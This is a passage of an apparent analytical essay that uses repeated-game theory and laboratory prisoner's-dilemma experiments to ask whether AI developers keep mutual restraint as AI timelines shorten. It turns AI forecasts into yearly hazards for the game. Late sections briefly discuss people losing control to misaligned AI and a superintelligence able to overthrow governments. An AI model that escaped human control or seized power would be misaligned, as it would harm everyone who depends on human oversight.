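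Some of this unravelling is hard to believe. With γ at 0.99, the chance of another round starts at 99.5% and takes about 160 rounds to fall to 60%, the critical value when x is 5. The chance that the game lasts that long is less than one in a billion billion. Yet in theory the players abandon restraint in round one because of what they would do in a round they will almost certainly never reach, and the reasoning that leads them there has well over a hundred steps. The argument is more convincing when the chance of an ending rises steeply and soon, because the reasoning then has only a few steps. Anyone who expects transformative AI within five years has few yearly rounds to reason through.

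Kim and Li (2022), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Time-Dependent Discounting*, prove that the folk theorem still holds when discount factors change over time, provided the factors in all rounds approach 1 together. Benoît and Krishna's game does not meet this condition. Raising γ makes the players more patient in any given round, but there are always later rounds in which the factor is close to one half.

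### Restraint by degrees

In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (Bernheim and Dasgupta, 1995), the discount factor approaches zero, as it would if the chance of another round gradually vanished. No round is certain to be the last, because that chance is never exactly zero.

If the players can only show restraint or break it, they break it from the start. A breach in the running example always gains 2. Once the discount factor is small enough, the entire future is worth less than that, and no threat can deter anyone. Benoît and Krishna include this case in their synthesis and extend the argument to any stage game with finitely many actions and a single equilibrium. Outside the equilibrium, some player can always gain at least a fixed amount by deviating, and the future is eventually worth less than that.

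Many real choices are matters of degree. A developer can delay telling regulators about a new system by a week or by a year, and it can trim a safety test instead of dropping it. Suppose each side chooses a level of restraint x between 0 and 1. Each side starts with a basic payoff of 1, and its restraint lowers its own payoff by 2x² and raises the other side's by 4x. If both sides show full restraint, each gets 3, and if neither shows any, each gets 1, as before.

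If both players choose a restraint level of x, each gets 1 + 4x − 2x², and a player who drops to zero gains 2x². When x falls from 1 to 0.1, the gain from dropping to zero shrinks a hundredfold, from 2 to 0.02, while the benefit of mutual restraint shrinks only about fivefold, from 2 to 0.38. A small amount of restraint can therefore survive even when the players expect little from future dealings.

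To find out how much, suppose that in round t + 1 the players show as much restraint as they can sustain. The temptation in that round, 2x(t + 1)², is then equal to the value of all the restraint that follows it. Seen from round t, everything at stake from the next round onwards is worth

δ(t) × [4x(t + 1) − 2x(t + 1)² + 2x(t + 1)²] = 4δ(t)x(t + 1).

The temptation in round t, 2x(t)², can be at most this large. The most restraint that the players can sustain in round t is therefore given by

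x(t)² = 2δ(t)x(t + 1),

up to the maximum of 1.

At a constant discount factor δ of 0.4, the solution is x = 0.8. This changes the earlier result for the game in which δ is 0.9 for ten rounds and 0.4 in every later round. Players with an all-or-nothing choice showed no restraint in any round, but players who can adjust their restraint by degrees can show full restraint for the first ten rounds and 80% of full restraint after that.

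The next table applies the same equation to a discount factor that stays at 0.9 for a long time, drops to 0.4 and then halves every round, approaching zero.

| Discount factor in the round | Restraint if all or nothing | Most restraint if by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (two rounds before the drop) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 (one round before the drop) | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
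| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The players hold back a little less in each round, but they never stop altogether. They hold back in one round because they would otherwise lose the slightly smaller amount of restraint in the next, which depends in the same way on the round after that.

This works only if the discount factor does not fall too fast. Bernheim and Dasgupta's condition, as Benoît and Krishna report it, is that the infinite sum

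ln δ(1)/2 + ln δ(2)/4 + ln δ(3)/8 + …

must stay above minus infinity. If it does, some restraint can survive. If it does not, the players can do no better than repeat the equilibrium of the single round. (The result also requires smooth payoffs and an equilibrium that leaves room for both sides to do better.) The powers of two come from the square in the equation for x. Each step back towards the present takes a square root, which halves the logarithm, so a discount factor t rounds away has its logarithm halved t times.

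The condition is lenient enough that the discount factor could fall tenfold in every round and still meet it. It fails if the factor is squared in every round, going from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.06 and 0.004. The value of the future then shrinks as fast as the temptation does, and is too little to sustain even a tiny amount of restraint.

Benoît and Krishna use the same property to show that any positive threat at the end of a game, however small, can sustain restraint if players can adjust their conduct finely and the single-round equilibrium leaves room for improvement. The players can start with a departure from that equilibrium so slight that the threat outweighs the gain from a breach, and the value of that slight restraint supports more restraint in earlier rounds. In one example, competing firms need only a penny to divide at the end. Benoît and Krishna also suggest that the gold watch some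 companies give to retiring employees may work this way, though it is worth very little compared with a lifetime's wages.

How reassuring this is depends on the kind of breach. Reporting to regulators and the thoroughness of safety tests come in degrees, so they might weaken gradually as the end approaches. Taking lasting control of a powerful technology is much closer to all-or-nothing. A leader who could do it would gain a large fixed amount even if everyone else were showing little restraint, so the harsher version of the theory would apply.

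### A hazard that changes unpredictably

The players so far have known in advance how the chance of the game ending would change from round to round. But expectations about AI shift with new results, and a leader may learn only this year how long the present arrangement is likely to last.

Baye and Jansen (1996) studied repeated games in which the discount factor changes randomly each round, independently of earlier rounds. According to Barlo and Ürgün (2011), in *Stochastic Discounting in Repeated Games*, Baye and Jansen found that the folk theorem holds if players act before they learn the current discount factor, but that players who learn it first can no longer reach the best average payoffs.

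Suppose δ is 0.9 in three-quarters of rounds, on average, and 0.1 in the rest, so its mean is 0.7. Players who act before learning a round's δ can only use the mean. For them, L is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and they show restraint in every round.

Players who learn it first will break restraint in the bad rounds, when L is at most 0.1 × (1 + 2.3) = 0.33. In the good rounds they still have other good rounds to lose. The expected number of these, discounted to the next round, is 0.75/0.3 = 2.5, so L is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. Restraint returns after the bad rounds instead of unraveling, because better rounds are always likely to follow. The average payoff is 2.5 instead of 3.

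*Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* (Dal Bó 2007), the published version of the 2002 paper, models a case where restraint can be partial. Firms keep prices high by threatening a price war, and they see the current discount factor before they set their prices. If the average factor is high enough, a low draw reduces the profits they can sustain but does not eliminate them. With two firms and the numbers above, Dal Bó's formula gives full monopoly profits when the factor is high and about 27% of them when it is low.

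More surprisingly, wider swings in the discount factor reduce the profits that firms can sustain, even if its average stays the same. Good periods cannot make up for bad ones, because profits cannot rise above the monopoly level. Firms then expect to lose less in a price war, which weakens the threat of one in every period. Dal Bó suggests that the same may apply to a partnership whose chance of ending varies. If so, volatile expectations about AI could weaken restraint between developers even if the average forecast stayed the same.

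Dal Bó also warns that the results may not hold if the discount factor follows a different kind of random process. This matters for AI because a breakthrough that shortens a leader's timeline this year will usually still count next year, so the hazard in each round depends partly on earlier rounds.

Barlo and Ürgün model shocks that build up in this way. Their discount factor moves in limited steps from round to round and can drift arbitrarily close to zero, although its expected value stays constant. They prove a folk theorem for this game, so patient players can still do well on average. But they also prove that in every equilibrium, players will almost surely go through stretches of non-cooperation of any given length. Once the factor has fallen far enough, even a run of favorable shocks cannot restore it within, say, twenty rounds, and the players know this. Barlo and Ürgün suggest that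 social contracts and institutions could support restraint when the prospect of future dealings no longer does. The result is less worrying if the discount factor stands for the chance of another round, because the game may well end before such a stretch arrives.

Leaders may also disagree about the hazard, and none can be sure what the others believe. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, show that each player then needs enough confidence that the other will cooperate, and that a more patient player needs less. In the running example, with a payoff of −1 for showing restraint alone, a player facing a constant hazard must see at least a 1/L probability that the other side will follow the trigger strategy. That is 11% when L is 9, 50% when it is 2 and 83% when it is 1.2. A higher hazard can therefore end restraint between rivals while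 L is still above the threshold, because each must be more confident that the other will cooperate.

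## What people do in experiments when the end is known, random or unclear

In theory, a known last round removes restraint from the start, while a random end can preserve it. Economists have tested this by paying students to play prisoner's dilemmas on computers. In the best-known experiment, students showed more restraint when the end was random, but they also showed a good deal in games where the theory predicts none. In very fast games, a fixed end can produce more restraint than a random one.

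### Rolling a die or counting the rounds

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared random and fixed endings with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether play continued. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, everyone knew that a game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. Because the average lengths match, a difference in behaviour should come from how the game ends. No two students met in more than one game, and Dal Bó chose the pairings so that a student's conduct could not influence later partners.

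The table gives the cooperation rate, the share of choices that showed restraint, in the longer games. It leaves out the first three games, when the students did most of their learning.

| Round | Random end, four rounds expected | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

In the fourth round of the fixed game, students had no future rounds to protect and cooperated about as often as students who met only once, roughly 10% of the time. Students whose game might still continue, depending on a die roll, cooperated three times as often. The gap in round one is smaller but more interesting, because both groups then expected the same number of rounds and the students with a fixed end still cooperated less. The shorter games followed the same pattern, with first-round cooperation at 31% when the end was random and 13% when it was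 fixed.

Even so, a third of the students cooperated at the start of a game in which backward induction rules out cooperation. With practice, the overall cooperation rate fell from 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth when games were certain to last four rounds, but rose from 40% to 46% when the die decided their length. Economics students cooperated less than others in the one-off and fixed-length games but not in the random ones, perhaps because some of them already knew the backward induction argument.

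Dal Bó also tested the critical discount factor, using two sets of payoffs with the same T of 100. In the first set, R was 65 and P was 35, which gives a critical value of 0.54. In the second, R was 75 and P was 45, which gives 0.45. A continuation probability of 1/2 lies between these values, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium only with the second set. At that probability, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. Among students who met only once, the second set produced no more mutual cooperation than the first, so friendlier participants do not explain the difference.

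But exceeding the critical value was far from enough to ensure cooperation. At a continuation probability of 3/4, well above both values, mutual cooperation reached only 21% and 26%. A leader whose effective discount factor is well above the critical value may therefore still break restraint, as many of these students did.

### Experience brings the collapse forward

Earlier experiments with a known last round seemed to contradict each other. In some, experienced players stopped cooperating sooner than beginners, as backward induction suggests they should, while in others they stopped later. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses the data from five such experiments, with 340 participants in all, and reports a new one at New York University in which most students played 30 games.

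They found that two kinds of learning had masked each other. Beginners switch back and forth between restraint and breach. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy. They show restraint up to a chosen round, or until the other player breaks it, and never return to it. This makes the early rounds more cooperative, but the chosen round also gradually moves earlier, because a player who expects a breach in round seven does best by breaking restraint in round six. Students thus learn backward induction about one step at a time, by playing against people who are doing the same.

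The shift toward earlier breaches was slow. In eight-round games with a modest temptation to defect, among pairs that got past round one without a breach, the most common round for a first breach moved one round earlier for every ten games played. First-round cooperation was still rising in the second half of the session.

The new experiment had four versions, with four or eight rounds and a small or large temptation (T was 63 or 87). R was always 51 and P was always 39. The third column below shows what a player gets by breaking restraint in every round against someone who follows the trigger strategy. The fourth shows how confident a player must be that the other will follow the trigger strategy, rather than break restraint from the start, for the player to gain by following it too.

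| Version | Restraint in every round | Breach from round one | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | Games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, T = 87 | 204 | 204 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 rounds, T = 87 | 408 | 360 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 rounds, T = 63 | 204 | 180 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| 8 rounds, T = 63 | 408 | 336 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle versions would require the same confidence, although one has four rounds and the other eight. If people cooperated in long games because they could not think through so many steps, the eight-round version should have produced more cooperation, but the difference in first-round cooperation was not statistically significant. A longer game seems to help mainly because the players have more to gain from cooperating.

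The size of the temptation also affects how fast restraint unravels. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated 1,000 games. With eight rounds and the small temptation, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, while in the other three versions it soon fell below 10%. When they gave the simulated students from the eight-round, small-temptation version the larger temptation, without changing how those students learned, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

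### When players are unsure of the date

Neyman, Samuelson and Salmi showed that, in theory, doubt about when the game ends or about what others know can sustain restraint. It seems to do so in practice too, at least partly. In the laboratory game where one player received the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower, many players kept cooperating past the number of rounds they had been given.

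This was not necessarily naive. Suppose my number is 20 and the payoffs are those of the running example. If I break restraint in round 20, I gain at most 2 immediately. But there is about an even chance that the game will go on for five more rounds. If it does, I lose 2 in each of the next four rounds and 4 in the last, when I could have exploited a partner who did not know the game was ending. Those losses total 12, so the expected loss is about 6, which is more than the gain.

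In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) had 384 participants in Jena play games of 7 to 17 rounds. Each participant could ask for the exact number of rounds beforehand, but about 22% preferred not to know. Refusing could be a way of promising to cooperate, since someone who doesn't know which round is the last cannot plan to exploit it.

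When neither player knew how long the game would last, the cooperation rate fell only slightly at the end, from 33% in the second-to-last round to 30% in the last. When both knew, it fell from 38% to 14%. When only one player knew, that player tended to take advantage of the other in the last round.

The uninformed pairs began with the highest cooperation rate of any group, but after round four they fell below the informed pairs and stayed there. The later difference was not statistically significant. Bruttel and colleagues suggest that people who cannot rule out that this round is the last fear being exploited and so stop cooperating first. Only a few pairs were uninformed, and some had chosen to be, so these players may have differed from the others from the start. The early drop is still notable because it began before round seven, when the game could not yet have ended.

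### A chance of continuing that falls during play

The most relevant experiment for AI would have no known last round, and the chance of another round would fall as play goes on. Experimenters normally keep this chance constant. The closest cases come from experiments designed to answer other questions.

In the Jena game, players who did not know the exact length knew the range, and knew that 11, 12 and 13 rounds were much less likely than the other lengths. They could therefore only roughly judge the hazard, which is the chance that the game would end in the round they had reached. Under the odds that Bruttel and colleagues programmed, the hazard was zero for the first six rounds, 11% in round seven and 16% by round ten. It then dipped to about 8% for three rounds before climbing to 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100% in round 17. Cooperation in uninformed pairs was already falling before the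 hazard began to rise. That early fall, the players' rough knowledge of the odds, the known maximum length, the dip in the hazard and the small number of pairs make it impossible to say how much of the fall in cooperation the hazard caused.

The other case has a sudden drop in the continuation probability instead of a gradual one. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, recruited 80 students and told all of them that they would play at least 22 rounds with the same partner. What they said about later rounds differed:

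| What students knew about the end | Cooperation rate, rounds 1–22 |
|---|---|
| Exactly 22 rounds | 42% |
| At least 22 rounds, nothing more | 51% |
| After round 22, a 1/6 chance of each further round | 60% |
| After round 22, a 5/6 chance of each further round | 61% |

The last two rows test the theory of a lasting rise in the hazard. With a payoff of 800 for mutual restraint, 350 for mutual breach and 1,000 for exploiting the other player, restraint is worthwhile only if the expected number of rounds still to come is at least 200/450, or 0.44. From round 22, that number is 5 with the higher continuation probability and 0.2 with the lower one. Restraint should therefore fail in round 22 for the group with the lower probability, and unravel from there back to round one. But the two groups behaved almost identically, and neither showed a significant drop in restraint as round 22 approached.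 Only the group that knew the exact end showed a significant drop, over its last three rounds.

This result should reassure anyone who fears that leaders will reason backwards from a bleak future, but it is weak evidence. Each version had only ten pairs, and their behaviour varied widely. When the end was known, three pairs cooperated almost every time, while six cooperated in a quarter of their choices or fewer. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each pair also played the repeated game only once, so nobody could learn from seeing cooperation break down. Normann and Wallace (2012), in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment*, likewise report no significant effect on average cooperation, and suggest that people may need to play the whole game several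 times before backward induction has much influence on their choices.

In Dal Bó's sessions, the continuation probability changed between games. Some students started with one-off games and moved up to a probability of 1/2 and then 3/4, while others played the same games in reverse order. At 1/2, the cooperation rate was 15% among students whose probability had been rising and 38% among those whose probability had been falling. The students had new partners each time, so they must have carried over a habit or an expectation about how other people behave. If this holds elsewhere, leaders whose timelines have recently shortened may keep acting for a while as if they still had a long future together.

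Some economists doubt that a laboratory experiment can have a truly constant hazard. Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich argued in 1997 that students know an experiment cannot go on for ever, whatever the die shows. If so, the real hazard would rise during every game with a random ending, even if the stated one stayed constant. A rising hazard might be expected to reduce cooperation steadily, but Dal Bó's data do not show this. In the games with a continuation probability of 3/4, cooperation fell to 25% by round seven but was back at 31% in round twelve, though few games lasted that long. Dal Bó attributes the fall partly to players punishing earlier breaches, and the recovery to some of those punishments ending.

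### When the other side can respond within seconds

In all these experiments, a player who suffers a breach has to wait until the next round to respond. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues removed most of that delay in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015). Their 240 participants, mainly students in Bologna, could switch between restraint and breach about six times a second by touching a screen. Each played 23 games. Depending on the version, a game lasted exactly 20 seconds, exactly 60 seconds, or a random time that averaged 20 or 60 seconds.

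In the 20-second games, students cooperated 63% of the time when the end was fixed and 52% when it was random, the opposite of Dal Bó's result. In the 60-second games, the rates were about the same, at 66% and 67%. Experience also had the opposite effect, delaying the collapse of cooperation that still came shortly before a fixed end. In the 60-second games, the collapse began 18 seconds before the end in the first few games and 7 seconds before it in the last few.

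Fast reactions limit how long a player can gain from a breach. Each player earned one point a second while both showed restraint. A player who broke it earned two points a second until the other reacted, and usually nothing after that. If the reaction takes one second, the breach earns two points in total, so it is profitable only when fewer than two seconds remain. In a game with long rounds, the player would have collected the higher payoff for a whole round. Unraveling also can only start from a last round, and in continuous time there is no last moment at which a player can act without risking a response.

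That explains why a fixed end did so little harm, but not why a random one did more. Bigoni and colleagues think random lengths made it harder for students to learn what worked. With an average length of 20 seconds, about one random game in ten ends within two seconds, and a player who breaks restraint in such a short game comes out ahead. Students therefore took longer to give up breaking restraint from the start of a game. To check this, Bigoni and colleagues ran another version with the same irregular lengths, but announced each one in advance. The cooperation rate was 57%, between the other two. Irregular lengths thus seem to reduce cooperation, and not knowing them seems to reduce it further.

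These results imply that, for AI developers, how quickly others can detect and respond to a breach matters as much as when the end comes. If a rival raises its prices or publishes its safety tests late, others can see this and react within days, long before the rival gains much from the breach. This kind of restraint might therefore last until quite close to a known end. But if a rival trains a model in secret, others may not find out for months. Bigoni and colleagues caution that their result applies when each side observes the other's actions continuously and perfectly, and that imperfect observation may remove the benefit of acting quickly. A quick reaction also doesn't help against a breach that delivers the whole prize at once and leaves nobody able to respond.

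### Two endings outside the laboratory

Bigoni and colleagues also discuss two companies that ran ferries across the English Channel. As the opening of the Channel Tunnel approached, both knew that they would soon lose the best part of their market. They raised their prices substantially, although they should have started undercutting each other if the shrinking future had weakened their restraint. Szymanski, who studied the case in 1996, suggested that they had less reason to fear the regulator, which was unlikely to intervene when the tunnel would soon bring prices down anyway. But Szymanski could not explain why competition between the two had not kept prices low. Bigoni and colleagues think the reason may be that each company could quickly see and match the other's fares.

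The companies cooperated with each other while taking advantage of their passengers. AI developers could do something similar. They watch each other closely and could keep an understanding among themselves while becoming less careful towards a public that was losing its ability to respond.

A much larger case comes from the online role-playing game *ArcheAge*. Before releasing it commercially, its makers ran a trial and told players that they would delete all characters and possessions when it ended. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, a 2017 study by Kang and colleagues, analysed about 270 million records of players' actions. It found no general outbreak of antisocial behaviour as the end approached, although a few outliers became more likely to do things like kill other players' characters. Most players did invest less in the future, completing far fewer quests and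 putting much less effort into developing their characters.

This is reassuring about ordinary people, but the players had little to gain from behaving badly. The wipe removed the fear of punishment, but it would also erase whatever they stole. Someone who gained control of advanced AI would expect to keep it after the end. The outliers are also more worrying when power is concentrated, because one such person among a handful of AI leaders could affect everyone, while a few killers among thousands of players spoil the game for their victims.

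### A few powerful people and one large prize

The experiments involve small sums (Dal Bó's students earned about $19 each) and prizes only moderately larger than the reward for restraint, so the fact that students reason backwards so slowly offers limited reassurance. In an eight-round game with the running example's payoffs and a prize of 20, a player who shows restraint throughout, with a partner who does the same, gets 8 × 3 = 24. A player who breaks it in round one gets 20 and then 1 in each of the other seven rounds, or 27 in total. This player would prefer the breach without any backward induction, even if the partner were certain to cooperate to the end. Restraint earns more only if the game lasts at least ten rounds.

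In Embrey and colleagues' experiment, students who played the shorter game with the large temptation faced a mild form of this problem. They could earn exactly as much by defecting in the first round as they would if both sides cooperated in every round, and by the second half of the session only a fifth of them cooperated in round one. A leader who expects transformative AI in five years and sees a prize of this size is in a worse position than those students.

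On the other hand, AI leaders are few and can talk to each other. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, find that larger groups cooperate less because each member has to trust more people. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, find the same in continuous time, even though they kept the critical discount factor constant as they added players. In one game, Vespa and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of choices were cooperative once play was under way, but the rate rose to 80% when participants could exchange messages freely beforehand.

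The messages worked by removing doubt about what the others would do. They had no such effect when Vespa and colleagues lowered the discount factor until cooperation was barely an equilibrium. Talks between developers may therefore be most useful while their leaders still expect a fairly long future. Talks may achieve little once short timelines lower the effective discount factor to the critical value, which happens sooner when the prize is large.

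AI leaders will also play this game only once. They cannot watch restraint collapse thirty times and learn to abandon it first, so they are more like Normann and Wallace's students than the practised players at New York University. But they have advisers, plenty of time and much stronger reasons to think carefully. Some may work out in advance what the New York University players had to learn from experience.

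Averages are also a poor guide to what any one leader will do. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), participants knew that their opponent was a computer following the trigger strategy, so they could work out the best reply by arithmetic, without guessing at its intentions or considering its feelings. Only 1–3% of them played exactly as rational choice theory predicts. People evidently bring habits, mistakes and principles of their own to these games, so some will hold back when it doesn't benefit them and others will break restraint even when holding back would. These differences partly cancel out in a laboratory, but if five leaders would each hold back with a probability of 90%, independently of one another, the chance that all five do so is only 59%.

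## From AI forecasts to a yearly chance that the game ends

The threat of punishment stops restraining a leader with patience 0.95 once the yearly chance that the game ends passes about 6% for a prize of 20, 18% for a prize of 10, or 47% for the ordinary prize of 5. But AI forecasters seldom state a yearly chance. They usually give a date by which some kind of AI has a certain probability of arriving, and its arrival may or may not end other people's power to respond.

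### From a date to a yearly chance

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two forecasters with different timelines: Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further.

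If the hazard is h every year, the chance that the explosion has not happened after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. About 2.1 years remained until the start of 2029, so Erdil's forecast implies

(1 − h)^2.1 = 0.8,

which gives an h of about 10%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, some 13.5 years away. Setting (1 − h)^13.5 equal to 0.5 gives about 5% a year.

These are averages, and the hazard may vary from year to year. If an explosion before 2029 would also bring full automation, Erdil's two forecasts are consistent only if the hazard falls to about 4% after 2028. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a more cautious figure, a 10–20% chance over three years of a feedback loop strong enough to compress about ten years of progress into six months. That averages between 3.5% and 7% a year. Erdil's near-term figures therefore fall on both sides of the 6% limit for the large prize.

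### Different forecasts of different events

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%, which averages at least 28% a year. Two weeks earlier, his group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development down by much. Less than fourteen months remained until 2028, so this amounts to between 31% and 60% a year.

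Surveys of wider groups give much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039 and a 50% chance that they would by 2050.

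Multiplying these figures gives a 20% chance by 2039, or just under 2% a year. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people. The event is also more demanding than the end of the game requires, since a developer could keep its strongest system to itself and escape everyone's control before the panel had a commercial product to judge.

The forecasting site Metaculus falls in between. As of February 2026, its users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. The 25% chance averages 7–9% a year, depending on whether "by 2029" includes that year. 80,000 Hours points out that the forecast's definition of AGI is too strict because it requires robotic skills, but also too loose because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

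The leaders' own forecasts matter most here. 80,000 Hours summarises them as expecting AGI in two to five years. If that range refers to their median dates, it implies a 13% to 29% chance each year that AGI arrives. The leaders may exaggerate how soon AGI will come to attract investors, in which case the yearly chance they privately believe in is lower.

The table shows what each forecast would mean for a leader with patience 0.95 if arrival always ended the game.

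| Whose forecast | Event | Average yearly chance | Effective discount factor | Prizes at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Forecasting Research Institute | AGI on sale, and a panel agrees | under 2% | 0.93 | 5, 10, 20 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 5% | 0.90 | 5, 10, 20 |
| Metaculus users | AGI, including robotics | 7–9% | 0.86–0.88 | 5, 10 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | 10% | 0.86 | 5, 10 |
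| Company leaders | AGI, loosely defined | 13–29% | 0.67–0.83 | 5, and 10 at the lower end |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 28% or more | 0.68 or less | 5, unless the chance exceeds 47% |
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work automated | 31–60% | 0.38–0.65 | 5, except at the upper end |

Even quite short timelines leave ordinary restraint intact. A leader who shares Erdil's view of the explosion has good reason to keep small promises, and a leader who expects AGI in two years mostly does too. But with a prize of 20, the threat of punishment fails even at hazards that many people in the field would consider moderate.

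The surveys may understate the hazard. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting political events, had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

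### When arrival leaves others able to respond

Let q be the chance that the arrival of the AI in question ends other people's power to respond. The yearly hazard for the game is then h × q, and

effective discount factor = patience × (1 − h × q).

Suppose a leader with patience 0.95 expects a 10% chance of arrival each year. If arrival is certain to end the game, the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, which is too low to sustain restraint when the prize is 20. If the chance that arrival ends the game, q, is 0.3, the factor is 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92, which is high enough to sustain restraint for the same prize. With the ordinary prize, restraint holds in both cases.

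For the large prize, the dividing line is a q of about 0.58 at a 10% chance of arrival and about 0.21 at Kokotajlo's 28%. A leader with very short timelines may therefore still show restraint if there is a four-in-five chance that others could punish a breach after arrival. People disagree about how much leverage staff, investors and governments would keep in a transformed economy, and no survey gives a value for q. Beliefs about q can matter as much as timelines, because a 30% chance of arrival with a q of 0.2 gives the same hazard as a 6% chance of an event that is sure to end the game.

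The right value of q also depends on which event counts as arrival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes several events that timelines can refer to, including the development of a system with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome in practice. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but considers it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. Roughly, q measures the gap between these two estimates.

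Lifland and colleagues define a company as having a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. At that point, the company's human researchers could no longer restrain their leader by threatening to resign. Courts, customers and governments might still restrain the leader, so this milestone could weaken punishment without ending the game.

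Some forecasts already include most of the doubt that q measures. In Patel (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. Multiplying this estimate by a low q would count the same doubt twice. If q is close to 1, the effective discount factor is about 0.63, which is high enough to sustain restraint for the ordinary prize but not for a prize of 10.

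But a system that can overthrow a government might not obey the person who built it. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI, whose goals differ from theirs, unless companies slow down substantially. A leader who agreed would face a high hazard but a smaller prize. If lasting control is worth 20, and the leader has an even chance of keeping it and otherwise gains nothing, the expected prize is 10. The largest tolerable hazard then rises from 6% to 18%. Leaders are hardest to restrain when they expect AI to arrive soon and to do what they tell it.

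Both Christiano's estimate and that of Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival this year should lower a one-in-three hazard to about 23%. Other dangers add to the yearly chance that the game ends. If there is already a 3% yearly chance that a company will fail or its leader will be dismissed, restraint with a prize of 20 holds only if AI adds no more than about another 3%.

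Slow detection lowers these limits considerably. If a breach stays hidden for one extra year, the square of the effective discount factor must reach the critical value. In the case with a 10% chance of arrival and a q of 0.3, the square of 0.92 is about 0.85. Restraint that would have survived prompt detection now fails with a prize of 20. The largest tolerable hazard falls as follows:

| Prize | Others detect a breach at once | A breach stays hidden for one extra year |
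|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 7% |
| 20 | 6% | 0.4% |

The limit in the last row is so low because the row assumes the leader wins the large prize twice. If the leader can take it only once and gets the usual 3 in the second hidden year, the delay only postpones the punishment and lowers the limit from 5.8% to 4.9%. Prompt detection is therefore most valuable against breaches that benefit the leader again every year, such as secretly training models with resources promised to safety work.

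### What a quiet year teaches

The hazard may well fall with each year that passes without transformative AI, because each such year is evidence that progress is slower than the most worried forecasters thought. This can happen even though any eventual arrival is getting closer.

A leader might give equal weight to two views, one in which the yearly chance of arrival is 40% and one in which it is 3%. The leader's estimate for the first year is the average, 21.5%. If that year passes without arrival, the leader's confidence in the first view falls from 50% to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.97), or 38%, because such a year has a probability of 60% on the first view and 97% on the second. The estimate for the second year is then 17%. The table continues the calculation for a q of 1 and patience of 0.95. Its last column gives L, the expected number of later rounds, discounted to the present.

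| Quiet years so far | Confidence in the 40% view | Chance of arrival in the next year | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 21.5% | 6.5 |
| 1 | 38% | 17.1% | 7.8 |
| 2 | 28% | 13.2% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 19% | 10.1% | 9.7 |
| 4 | 13% | 7.7% | 10.4 |
| 5 | 8% | 6.1% | 10.9 |

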